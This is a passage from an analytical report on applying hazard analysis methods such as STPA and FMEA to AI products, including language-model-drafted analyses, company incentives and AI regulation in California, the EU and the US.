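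The standard appeared only in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start. Thomas and Young also teach STPA, and they concluded that the team had applied the method incorrectly. They may be right, but if supporters blame every failure on poor execution, no failure can count against the method. STPA is also more expensive for a company to adopt if talented engineers cannot apply it without expert help.

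Google can supply that help more easily than most companies. It has engineers whose job is to prevent outages, a technical writer who develops STPA courses, and a connection to the researchers who created the method. The SREs' goals also match the purpose of the analysis, whereas an AI product team's goals usually favour launching the product. A small company could spare 27 hours of engineers' time for a design like the road closure system, but it would probably have to hire a facilitator.

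Even within Google, adoption appears to be partial. According to Klein and colleagues, Barroso has spent five years applying STPA and CAST to dozens of critical internal systems, and the methods have spread to other products. Yet Google still says it is "exploring" the accident model behind them. Despite its success with software outages, STPA is not yet a visible part of the safety framework published by Google DeepMind, which belongs to the same corporate group.

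## Making the analysis cheaper with adapted methods and language models

Google has its own STPA courses and experts who can help beginners. Few other companies have these, so researchers have looked for ways to do hazard analysis with less training and time. Some have adapted the methods for AI teams, and others use language models to draft part of the analysis.

### Versions rewritten for AI teams

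Most guides to STPA use examples from fields such as nuclear power, and software engineers struggle to recognise their own work in them. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon present the Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), a guide for people who build AI systems and have no training in system safety.

They developed PHASE by applying ordinary STPA to three systems: a model that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the text-to-image models that Rismani had studied earlier. PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but adds guidance on three decisions:

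- Which losses to consider. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is unacceptable, but people disagree about many of the harms AI can do. Analysts therefore consult published lists of AI harms, industry regulations and research with the people affected. They include poor performance and social harms as well as injuries.
- Where to draw the boundary of the analysis. The options include data collection, model development and everyday use. A boundary around the model alone works less well, because developers do not directly control what a model learns.
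- Which unsafe control actions to look for. Analysts check for malfunctions, for poor design decisions or misuse, and for failures of communication between teams.

In the sepsis case, for example, the data team might include measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model could then do well in tests but add little to what doctors already suspect. The control structure also depends heavily on local rules. The warning is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, it is a command and the model belongs above the doctors in the diagram.

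The three researchers claim that PHASE helps analysts find hazards that build up from separate small problems, take social factors into account, trace each harm to the people who could prevent it, and update the analysis as the system changes. Ordinary STPA already offers much of this, so the main question is whether PHASE makes these benefits easier to get, and there is little evidence on that. Four graduate students tried an early draft, and their comments improved the wording. Nobody has measured whether beginners finish sooner or find more hazards with PHASE than with the original handbook, and the researchers say that PHASE still requires adequate expertise and time.

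FMEA has been adapted differently, by making it part of a larger procedure. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji and colleagues (2020) proposed a way for companies to audit their own AI systems before release. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The auditors begin the FMEA during mapping, so they can use its results to choose tests. This gives the FMEA a purpose and people responsible for it, which a voluntary worksheet often lacks. However, Raji and colleagues illustrated the procedure with invented examples, which cannot show how many hazards it would find in a real product. *From Silos to Systems* groups the proposal with tools for finding points of failure in a model, and argues that existing tools mostly examine the parts of an AI system separately.

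### Starting from other people's findings

A team can also save time by reusing earlier analyses. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* (Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of ten studies into a database of 419 failure modes, each linked to a step of treatment. A small clinic could start from these rather than a blank worksheet. During the trial, users submitted 14 more failure modes, several of them new to the database.

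Radiotherapy clinics follow similar steps, whereas AI products differ widely. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, tried to address this with software that matches the description of a new product with records of 2,034 past AI incidents, then suggests how a similar failure might arise in the new product. The 21 people who tried it considered a wider range of risks and used more evidence from incidents. The software also chose better incidents than a simpler method in 86 per cent of comparisons, but a language model judged them. Past incidents can suggest failure modes for an FMEA, though not entirely new ones.

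### A trail assistant analysed for two dollars

Even with a better guide or a database, people still have to write the analysis. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner used GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, to draft most of an STPA. They deliberately chose a product that seems harmless, a chatbot that recommends walking trails. It was based on an existing assistant inside ChatGPT and would search an online database when a user asked for, say, a dog-friendly walk in a certain district.

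The analysis went as follows:

1. The model suggested people and organisations with a stake in the product. The final list had 20, including users, developers, local businesses and the organisations that manage trails.
2. For each stakeholder, the model suggested what they value and turned this into losses, 145 in total.
3. For each loss, it proposed hazards, which came to 1,159. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.
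4. The model merged similar hazards while the researchers controlled how broad each entry became. This left 50.
5. The researchers chose three of the 50, and the model proposed 10 to 15 safeguards for each. The researchers adopted some, rewrote or combined others, and drew a control structure that included them.
6. They picked one command in the diagram, a data scientist's decision to change the language model or its prompt. GPT-4o then worked through a checklist of ways in which this command could be unsafe.

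When the researchers reviewed the safeguards in their new design, they found that nothing ensured anyone would look at the dashboard they had added for monitoring the chatbot, or keep looking after too many notifications. Similarly, supervisors at Uber's self-driving unit seldom watched its recordings of operators. For the chatbot, the researchers added automatic alerts, a procedure for eliminating false ones, and a named person to check in with the operator every month.

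People still had to decide which stakeholders to include, how far to merge the hazards, which hazards to pursue and which safeguards were worth their cost. These decisions shaped the result more than the model's speed did. The researchers pursued three hazards: weak personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They did not pursue another hazard on their list, recommending trails "during hazardous conditions", which could kill a walker. An illustration does not have to cover the worst hazard, but a hurried team could make the same choice on a real product.

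The example also uses STPA's terms loosely. One loss is "lack of personalization", and its hazard, that the system does not support customisation, is almost the same thing. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about ten hazards, but even the merged list has five times that many.

Hong and colleagues present their work as a position paper with one example. Nobody analysed the same chatbot without a language model, so the example cannot show what GPT-4o missed, or whether three developers could have found the most useful entries by talking for an hour.

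### How the drafts compare with experts' work

Other researchers have asked experts to check language models' output. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a 2024 test in which about half of the unsafe control actions written by ChatGPT needed correction. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* reports much better results from 2025. Its developers gave GPT-4o losses, hazards and the STPA handbook's control structure for an aircraft's brakes, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful.

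The figure for loss scenarios is too generous. The prompt included hazards from other systems that the handbook uses as examples, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those. One described a satellite that could not collect scientific data because of a communication error. The reviewers rated all 22 correct and useful, although they have nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. Without them, the number rated correct and useful falls from 49 to 27. The five scenarios printed as examples all begin with a malfunction, an error or a structural failure, which an FMEA could also find. None describes the interactions between working parts that STPA was designed to reveal. The handbook may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, which would have made the task easier.

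The same framework did better at a more clerical task. When GPT-4o checked 75 pairs of hazards and losses, it found every link marked in the handbook. It also suggested extra links, and at least one, between unnecessary exposure to radiation and physical injury, was a real omission from the handbook.

Language models have also drafted HAZOPs, the team studies common in chemical plants. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid, so similarity doesn't reliably show whether an analysis is right. The models also proposed mostly procedural safeguards, which can turn into another item on a checklist. In *Large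 language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone on an STPA, failed to apply systems thinking or to follow up their own earlier answers.

These results are evidence against letting a model do the analysis alone, and few researchers recommend doing so. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for a 2026 safety symposium, tested AI assistance in the early stages of a HAZOP. They split the task into several prompts with worked examples, applied it to a portable water production system, and asked experts on the system to review the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a workflow in which engineers approve a description of the system before the model proposes any hazards. On a small manufacturing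 example, this workflow produced a better set of hazards than a plain chatbot and took experts less time than traditional workshops, but it found fewer hazards than experts working without it.

### A second look at a radiotherapy planner

The most useful test added language models to two FMEAs that experts had already carried out on the Radiation Planning Assistant, an AI system that outlines organs and tumours on a scan and plans a patient's radiotherapy. The larger FMEA listed 290 failure modes. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) asked physicists, software developers and quality engineers who knew the system to look for further failure modes, each with a language model of their choice.

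The models produced 190 candidates. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 failure modes that the earlier analyses had not listed. The team rated most of them as minor, and only three had a risk priority number (RPN) above the cut-off of 125:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skip a quality check because they think the software has done it | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
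| Each person assumes that a colleague is responsible for checking | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| Nobody has the job of checking the outlines | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |

All three concern people's responsibilities, which suggests a language model can draw attention to more than the software. Two groups of users in South Africa found the risks plausible but said their own clinics had safeguards against them.

The study does not show how much the models contributed on their own, because experienced staff wrote the prompts and refined the answers, and no comparison group spent the same time looking for failure modes without a model. The top failure mode also resembles one from an earlier FMEA, where physicists omitted a necessary quality check, but Nair and colleagues count it as new because the cause is different. One candidate the team rejected was "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions". The wording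 is vague, but accident investigators have often found that this kind of silence contributed to a disaster. A team interested in safety culture might have kept it and asked who in the clinic was reluctant to speak.

The models were much worse at scoring. They gave the 79 failure modes an average severity of 7.3, compared with the team's 4.1, and judged them much harder to detect. The models' average RPN was 110, about three times the team's 36. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, likewise found that language models speed up writing an FMEA but rate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. A team could reasonably use a model to suggest failure modes, then score them without it.

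Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones are far more capable, so the error rates may overstate today's problem. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the researchers' STPA tool analysed its own design using different pairs of models. A pair that included Claude Opus 4.8 identified all eight precautions the researchers had derived for such tools, such as logging every request, while an older pair identified three. But the older pair identified six when the researchers removed the tool's governing rules from the prompt, so the instructions mattered as well as the model. The scoring also relied on matching keywords rather than expert judgement. A fair test of current models would give them a real system and compare their findings with those of a team that had the same information and a fixed number of hours.

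### More entries than anyone will read

Generating the trail assistant's 1,159 hazards cost two dollars. If a developer spent one minute on each, reading them would take about 19 hours, or $1,900 at an assumed $100 an hour. The numbers grow quickly at later stages. A system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions, one per command in each of STPA's four categories, and 320 loss scenarios if each unsafe action has four types of cause. Hong and colleagues found that the analysis soon became unmanageable and could feel like "a bureaucratic paper-heavy compliance activity".

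Merging similar entries helps, but it can hide differences. One of the trail assistant's 50 hazards combines recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas with recommending trails in dangerous conditions. The first could damage a habitat and the second could kill someone, and they need different safeguards.

A better remedy is to limit the analysis before the model starts writing. The trail assistant had about eight hazards for each loss. If the team had chosen the five worst losses, it would have had about 40 hazards, which one person could read in under an hour. This would leave some stakeholders out, but the team would know which ones and could return to them later.

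### Hazards that nobody told the model about

A language model can suggest that an urgent message might end up in the clinic's routine queue, because this could happen at any clinic with two queues. But someone has to supply the facts that nurses read the routine queue only once a day and that the manager hears about false alarms but not missed messages. A description written by the model's developer would probably leave both out.

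This limits how much time language models can save, because learning how the system works usually takes longer than the STPA itself. The models could save more time where the information is already organised. *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), from the US National Reactor Innovation Center, describes a tool that drafted a chapter of a nuclear safety analysis from a single store of approved engineering data. Experts judged the chapter an acceptable technical first draft. An AI company may have similar records of its code and designs, but it is less likely to have recorded which staff ignore which alerts.

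Software can prevent some omissions. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and category of unsafe control action. A language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a category. But the model also draws the control structure, and any controller it leaves out gets no slots. In one test, eight of a model's answers broke off partway, and the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable". A reviewer would have to check such entries to tell a safe command from an unfinished answer.

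The team can therefore get more from a language model by using it to generate questions. Given a sketch of the clinic's control structure, it could generate a question about how the manager learns of missed messages. A nurse could answer in a minute, which would reveal the missing feedback.

### Answers that change and references that do not exist

The choice of model affects the result. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* tested five models with the same tool on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. A company that used GPT-4o might think its analysis was complete with about a quarter as many entries, although the longer list may also contain more repetition.

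Repeated runs of the same model varied less, with the number of unsafe control actions usually differing by 12 per cent or less between random seeds. Even so, one of the researchers' early findings disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings. Runs that list a similar number of unsafe control actions may also list different ones, or incorrect ones.

Human teams vary too. The two hospital teams agreed on only 17 failure modes. Running a second model is much cheaper than assembling a second team, so a company can compare two models' analyses and discuss the points where they disagree. Recording the model, prompt and settings lets a reviewer see what changed between analyses.

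Some errors are harder to notice because the rest of the answer is sound. Sarchosoglou and colleagues built a GPT-4o assistant for their database and examined its answers to seven test questions in detail. The suggested precautions were plausible, but every answer contained something invented, most often a reference to a section of a guideline. The 51 radiotherapy professionals who tried the toolkit still gave the assistant a typical rating of 4 out of 5 for effectiveness. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and a reviewer should open every reference before anyone relies on it.

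### Engineers who check instead of thinking

Much of the value of a hazard analysis comes from doing it. Developers who have to work out when a command would be unsafe may discover that they understand the system differently from one another. They may never find this out if they only approve a finished list.

Siddique argues that an AI draft also narrows what its reviewers look for. They tend to adopt its categories, check its entries instead of searching for others, and doubt any hazard they identify that it omits. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the analysis. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants faced the same temptation to trust a fluent answer, although they were not doing hazard analysis.

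To compare ways of working, Siddique supposes that a person alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and an AI alone finds 65 per cent. If the person only reviews the AI's draft, the expected share is

AI's share + (1 − AI's share) × person's share × a × t

Here *a* is the fraction of the person's ability to find new hazards that remains after they read the draft, and *t* is the fraction of the usual time that managers allow. With *a* at 0.168 and *t* at 0.6, the result is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 × 0.168 × 0.6, or about 68 per cent, which is less than the person would have found alone.

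| Way of working | Share of hazards found in Siddique's example |
|---|---|
| The AI drafts and a person reviews | 68% |
| The person analyses and the AI only formats and cross-checks | 84% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| The person analyses first, then asks the AI for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose these values for illustration and did not measure them, so the table shows what follows from the assumptions. Some comparisons are also uneven. The 88 per cent comes mostly from having three people, who by the same formula would find almost as many hazards without the AI. Siddique states that a person reviewing a draft would do no worse than working alone if the AI could find 74 per cent of the hazards, but the formula gives a threshold of about 84 per cent.

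The result depends most on the reviewer's skill. If the reviewer alone would find half of the hazards, reviewing the AI's draft raises the share to about 67 per cent, even with the same losses of attention and time. Many AI companies have no one trained in hazard analysis, and some of their products get no such analysis. A mediocre draft could be an improvement for these companies, but it could make the analysis worse at a company with experienced safety engineers.

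Both kinds of company can reduce the risk by having people start the analysis themselves. The team could spend an hour listing hazards and sketching the control structure, then ask a model what is missing. Nair and colleagues also began with experts' earlier findings, though their staff used the models before discussing the new findings. A trial could test how much the order matters by giving similar teams the same product and the same number of hours to analyse it, and having half of them start with a model's draft.

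### What a cheaper analysis leaves unsolved

Adapted guides and language models reduce two of the obstacles that practitioners describe, by making the methods easier to start without special training and by shortening the writing. This could be enough to persuade a small team that wants to look for hazards but cannot spare a week. Hong and colleagues hope that these tools would also let a few safety experts support many more projects, but warn that untrained developers may do a more superficial analysis.

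A product team has less reason to skip an analysis that takes an afternoon. But managers who reward launches will still be unhappy if its findings delay one. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon expect a lack of incentives and resources to hinder adoption of STPA even with better guides. A faster analysis also doesn't help explain why a trained model makes a particular error, which was the hardest technical difficulty.

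Software also cannot give anyone the authority to act. A language model can write that nobody is assigned to check the outlines on a patient's scan, but only the head of the clinic can assign someone and give them the time to do it. Likewise, the monthly check-in with the trail assistant's operator will happen only if a manager assigns it.

Fear of liability may even grow. A company that lists 1,159 hazards and investigates three has a written record of 1,156 hazards it did not investigate, so its lawyers might prefer a short list or no list at all. The team could limit this problem by recording why it set each group of hazards aside, but that takes some of the time the model saved.

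Drafting with a language model also makes it easier to produce an analysis only for show. Even a careless FMEA used to take a team several hours, but a company can now generate a convincing worksheet in minutes. Siddique points out that it may look identical to one that engineers worked out carefully. An outside reviewer would have to ask who found each hazard, what the team knew before it consulted a language model, and what the company changed because of the analysis.

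## Changing incentives, responsibilities and rules

Better guides and language models make a hazard analysis quicker, but they cannot give a team a reason to start one or oblige anyone to act on the results. Managers can do both within a company, as can governments across an industry.

### Changes inside the company

When a review is voluntary, teams can save time by skipping it. Managers can remove this advantage by making the review a condition of every launch. Microsoft did this for security in 2004, after several computer worms had spread through its software. Its Security Development Lifecycle required product teams to work out how an attacker might exploit a design and to pass a final security review before release. Microsoft later reported 45 per cent fewer security flaws in the first year of Windows Vista than in the first year of Windows XP, though this is the company's own figure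 and depends on how hard people looked for flaws in each product. The programme has lasted more than 20 years, so a structured search for problems can survive in a company that releases software to deadlines.

Not every product needs the same review. By asking a few questions about who could be hurt, and how badly, a reviewer could clear a film recommender in ten minutes and send the clinic's message-sorting model for a full analysis.

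Naming an owner for each hazard would help with problems that every team assumes another team has checked. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' FMEA worksheets similarly name a person responsible for each action. Assigning an owner to each component is not enough, because the people in charge of the clinic's model and the nurses' schedule could both do their jobs well while urgent messages waited overnight. The manager, who can change both the threshold and the schedule, should own the delay itself. A safety specialist without that power would mostly be blamed for delays they could not fix. The company should also set a minimum standard for the owner's work, so that people do not refuse the role for fear of liability.

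Assessors at AI companies can usually only try to persuade a product team, so some need the authority to delay a release. After the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving unit let any employee ask for testing to stop, and Google's error budgets can hold up launches when a service fails too often. In both cases, leaders accepted the rule before they knew which test or launch it would delay. The authority does little good if an assessor reports to the manager whose launch they might delay, which is one reason to copy Uber's independent safety department.

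Giving employees credit for hazard analysis in performance reviews addresses the complaint that companies promote people for launches. In 2024, after state-backed hackers broke into its email service, Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review and tied part of its senior leaders' pay to it. Microsoft changed many other security practices around the same time, so the effect of the reviews is hard to isolate.

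A bonus for each hazard found would encourage lists as long as the trail assistant's, which had 1,159 entries, and a bonus for correct predictions would reward people for failures that nobody prevented. A company could instead give credit for a careful analysis even if it finds nothing, and share the credit with the product team when a finding improves the design.

Microsoft and Google used these arrangements for security and reliability, and Uber sold its unit before the unit's new safety system was complete. Their experience suggests that software companies can run such arrangements, but it doesn't show how much more hazard analysis AI companies would do as a result.

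### A seven-step trial at an AI developer

A company that doubts the value of STPA could try it on a small scale before changing its rules. Mylius proposes a pilot with seven steps:

1. Choose one threat and assign one or two people to analyse it with STPA.
2. Train them in the method if necessary.
3. Have them ask people who know the system's design and use how it works, then draw the control structure.
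4. List the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios.
5. Review and rank the results, and compare them with the hazards that the company's current methods have found.
6. Assess the impact of any new hazards, develop safeguards, and repeat the STPA to see whether the safeguards work.
7. Record the cost and weigh it against the number of new loss scenarios and the severity of the losses.

If the results are useful, the company can extend the work to other threats and reuse parts of the first analysis.

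The pilot avoids one problem Google had with its courses, because the company assigns the analysis to particular people instead of hoping that trainees will find time for it. The pilot would also produce the evidence practitioners said they wanted.

As designed, though, the pilot would favour STPA, because a second look at a system may find something new whatever the method. The company could correct for this by giving a red team the same number of hours on the same threat. Repeating the STPA in step 6 would also test the safeguards only on paper. A better check at the clinic would be to place a fictitious urgent message in the routine queue and measure how long the manager takes to hear about it.

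The seven steps also leave out the person who decides what to do with the findings. A company could require a senior manager to accept or reject each proposed safeguard by a set date and give reasons.

Mylius also wants developers to state in their safety frameworks which hazard analysis method they use, so that outsiders can better judge the developers' claims about risk. This would take very little effort. But outsiders can tell little about the quality of the work from the method's name, as the failed government-funded STPA showed. They would learn more if each developer also published who took part in the analysis, how many hours they spent on it and what the developer changed as a result.

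### Do the replies to objections hold up?

Mylius expects companies to object that STPA involves too much process. He replies that a team can focus on one loss and pursue only the unsafe control actions that could lead to it, but that it still needs a detailed control structure. Learning how the system works usually takes longer than performing STPA, so focusing on one loss shortens only the smaller part of the job. A team could save more time by also analysing only part of the system. Google's engineers found seven flaws in the road closure design after examining a fifth of its control structure.

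On cost, he argues that effort should be proportional to the possible harm, that defects become much more expensive to fix late in development, and that a company can reuse much of an analysis. The first argument is sound, and it easily justifies a pilot when the threat is severe. The second is weaker for online software, which a company can often correct within hours. It is strong when a release is irreversible, such as when a developer publishes a model's parameters and cannot recall the copies.

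Reuse is plausible because a company's departments and reporting lines change more slowly than its models. Mylius compares reuse with AUTOSAR, a shared car-software architecture whose adopters report lower development costs. He doesn't cite any company that has measured a similar saving with STPA.

His reply that companies can train staff or hire experts is most reassuring for a company that already employs safety specialists. Other companies should probably budget for a facilitator from the start, since the failed government project had talented engineers but no facilitator.

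The last objection is that STPA is subjective. Mylius answers that expert judgement may be the best option when data is scarce and the possible harm is severe, because statistical methods fail for events that have never happened. This is a good argument against demanding precise probabilities, but it does not make the experts' judgements reliable, and two teams may still produce very different lists. A company could have a second person draw the control structure independently and then investigate the differences, which would add only days to the pilot.

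### What California and the European Union require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is mandatory for the companies it covers, whereas a pilot depends on a willing company. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law's core provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires each of these developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

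The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, its internal governance and the risks from its own use of its models. The developer must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The law does not specify a hazard analysis method or require a systematic search for hazards.

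Its definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps to make certain weapons, acts criminally without meaningful human oversight or evades control. The definition would not cover a hospital network where one patient a month died because messages went unread.

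SB 53 addresses employees' fear of speaking up, though it does not mention safety culture. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations of the law or substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, and it may not retaliate against covered employees who report them.

Because a company has a duty to comply with its published framework, writing STPA into that framework, as Mylius recommends, would turn a voluntary practice into a legal obligation. The company's lawyers might therefore prefer a vague description.

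The framework must also explain how the company incorporates national and international standards. Carlucci and colleagues report that no established risk-management standard exists for general-purpose AI, so this requirement may not lead companies to adopt FMEA or STPA.

The European Union goes further on risk identification in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations it covers. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance in other ways, and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

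Companies that sign the code must follow a "structured process" to identify risks. They compile a list from the types of risk in an appendix, taking account of research, past incidents and near misses. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide whether it applies to the model. They must also consider several risks that the code specifies, and develop scenarios for every risk they identify.

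For the next stage, the code calls for "state-of-the-art" risk modelling but does not name FMEA or STPA. A company could use STPA to develop the scenarios, but would need another method to estimate probability, which the code requires and STPA does not provide. Under the code, companies must also define levels of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, which reinforces the approach developers already take. But they must also consider the software that others may build the model into, where they can reasonably foresee it.

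The code addresses organisation more directly than SB 53 does. A company's framework must describe who is responsible for assessing and reducing risk, and a separate measure commits the company to promoting a healthy risk culture. Its examples include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. These address the obstacles practitioners describe. However, an outsider would struggle to prove that a company's culture was unhealthy.

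The code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This statement may reassure lawyers about incident reports, but it does not cover a list of hazards the company knew about before an accident.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments for developers of the most capable models. (The administration uses "super intelligence" as its term for all AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

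- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that they also committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model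 safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

The reporting line to the board may be the most useful part, because it lets safety staff bypass a product manager who wants to launch. But the teams and auditors check whether existing controls work, so an auditor could miss a hazard that has no control. The companies could fix this by including a structured search for missing controls in the minimum standards due in January.

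| | SB 53 | EU code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Large developers of the most capable models | Developers of the most advanced models that sign | Six signatories |
| Risk identification | Describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Follow a structured process and write scenarios | Monitor capabilities and alignment |
| Organisation | Internal governance and anonymous reporting | Assigned responsibilities and a healthy risk culture | Internal team and board committee |
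| Names FMEA or STPA | No | No | No |
| Legal force | Law with civil penalties | Voluntary way to comply with a law | Voluntary |

### Standards for AI in vehicles

Carmakers have more specific guidance. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, lists FMEA among the methods for analysing malfunctions. ISO 21448 (2022) covers systems that work as intended but misjudge the road, which ISO 26262 was not designed for, and includes STPA in its guidance. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in vehicles, calls for a safety analysis of the AI system. The engineering association SAE International has also published recommended practices for using STPA on vehicles.

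These standards are voluntary, but some regulators expect a similar analysis. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries outside the United States apply to automated lane-keeping systems, requires manufacturers to open their safety analysis to inspection. It names FMEA, fault tree analysis and STPA, and accepts similar methods.

A regulator can therefore name particular methods without requiring one. This is easier for vehicles because a lane-keeping system has a defined task and obvious losses. A standard for general-purpose AI would probably have to apply to particular products or to the developer's operations.

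### Is the pace of competition fixed?

Practitioners often say that competition leaves no time for hazard analysis. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the main purpose was to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

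The manufacturing company's first STPA took three weeks, half the length of this six-week delay. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. The US Air Force's STPA of an AI-flown aircraft took about one to two weeks. Anthropic has not said it will use either period for hazard analysis, but a small team would have time for an analysis in either.

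The delay is evidence that a leading developer can choose to slow down, but weaker evidence that others can. Anthropic makes some of the strongest models and had just listed its shares, so it could afford to wait more easily than a start-up with six months of money left. The delay was also still under way in early December, so its cost was not yet known. Microsoft was also in a strong position when it stopped most Windows development for about two months in 2002 so that thousands of engineers could look for security flaws.

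*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also spread good practice. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety measure, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the measure. This is his own account of his company's influence. If he is right, engineers who care about hazard analysis could press employers on it by asking about it at interviews.

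One company's restraint may have little effect on the field. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes that essay but argues that a US slowdown is not enough without international agreement. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal.

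Most product teams are constrained less by competition than by their own managers, who set the launch date. Competition may rule out a year-long study, but it rarely rules out one like the road closure analysis, which took 27 hours of engineers' time. A legal requirement would reduce the remaining disadvantage, because competitors under the same law would have to spend the time too. Amodei supports legislation that includes risk assessment, testing and auditing, and wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

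### The case against mandates

A legal requirement can produce documents without making anything safer. Britain's Ministry of Defence required a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared between 2001 and 2005. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry completed by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that preparing the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open, and the ministry's project team accepted the work anyway.

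Opponents of mandates can fairly cite this case, but Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended making safety cases shorter and concentrating them on the main risks, rather than abandoning them. Mylius cites the review when he advises companies to keep STPA "action-focused". A regulator could apply the same lesson by picking a few findings and asking to see what the company changed in response, instead of checking that every section of a report is complete.

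Small companies have a different complaint. A first STPA of 300 person-hours would take a six-person start-up more than a week of everyone's time, and it might have to pay a facilitator as well. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added a $100 million revenue threshold to an earlier version of SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The final law raised the threshold to $500 million. Another Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", which the governor had vetoed, and describes its approach as light-touch and focused on transparency.

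Revenue is a reasonable basis for rules about the most capable models, which are very expensive to train, but it is a poor guide to the danger of a product built on one. A six-person start-up could sell the clinic its message-sorting tool, and a message missed by that tool would be just as dangerous as one missed by a large company's. Rules for such products could depend on the severity of the possible harm and let a small company begin with a few hours of analysis on the worst losses its product could cause.

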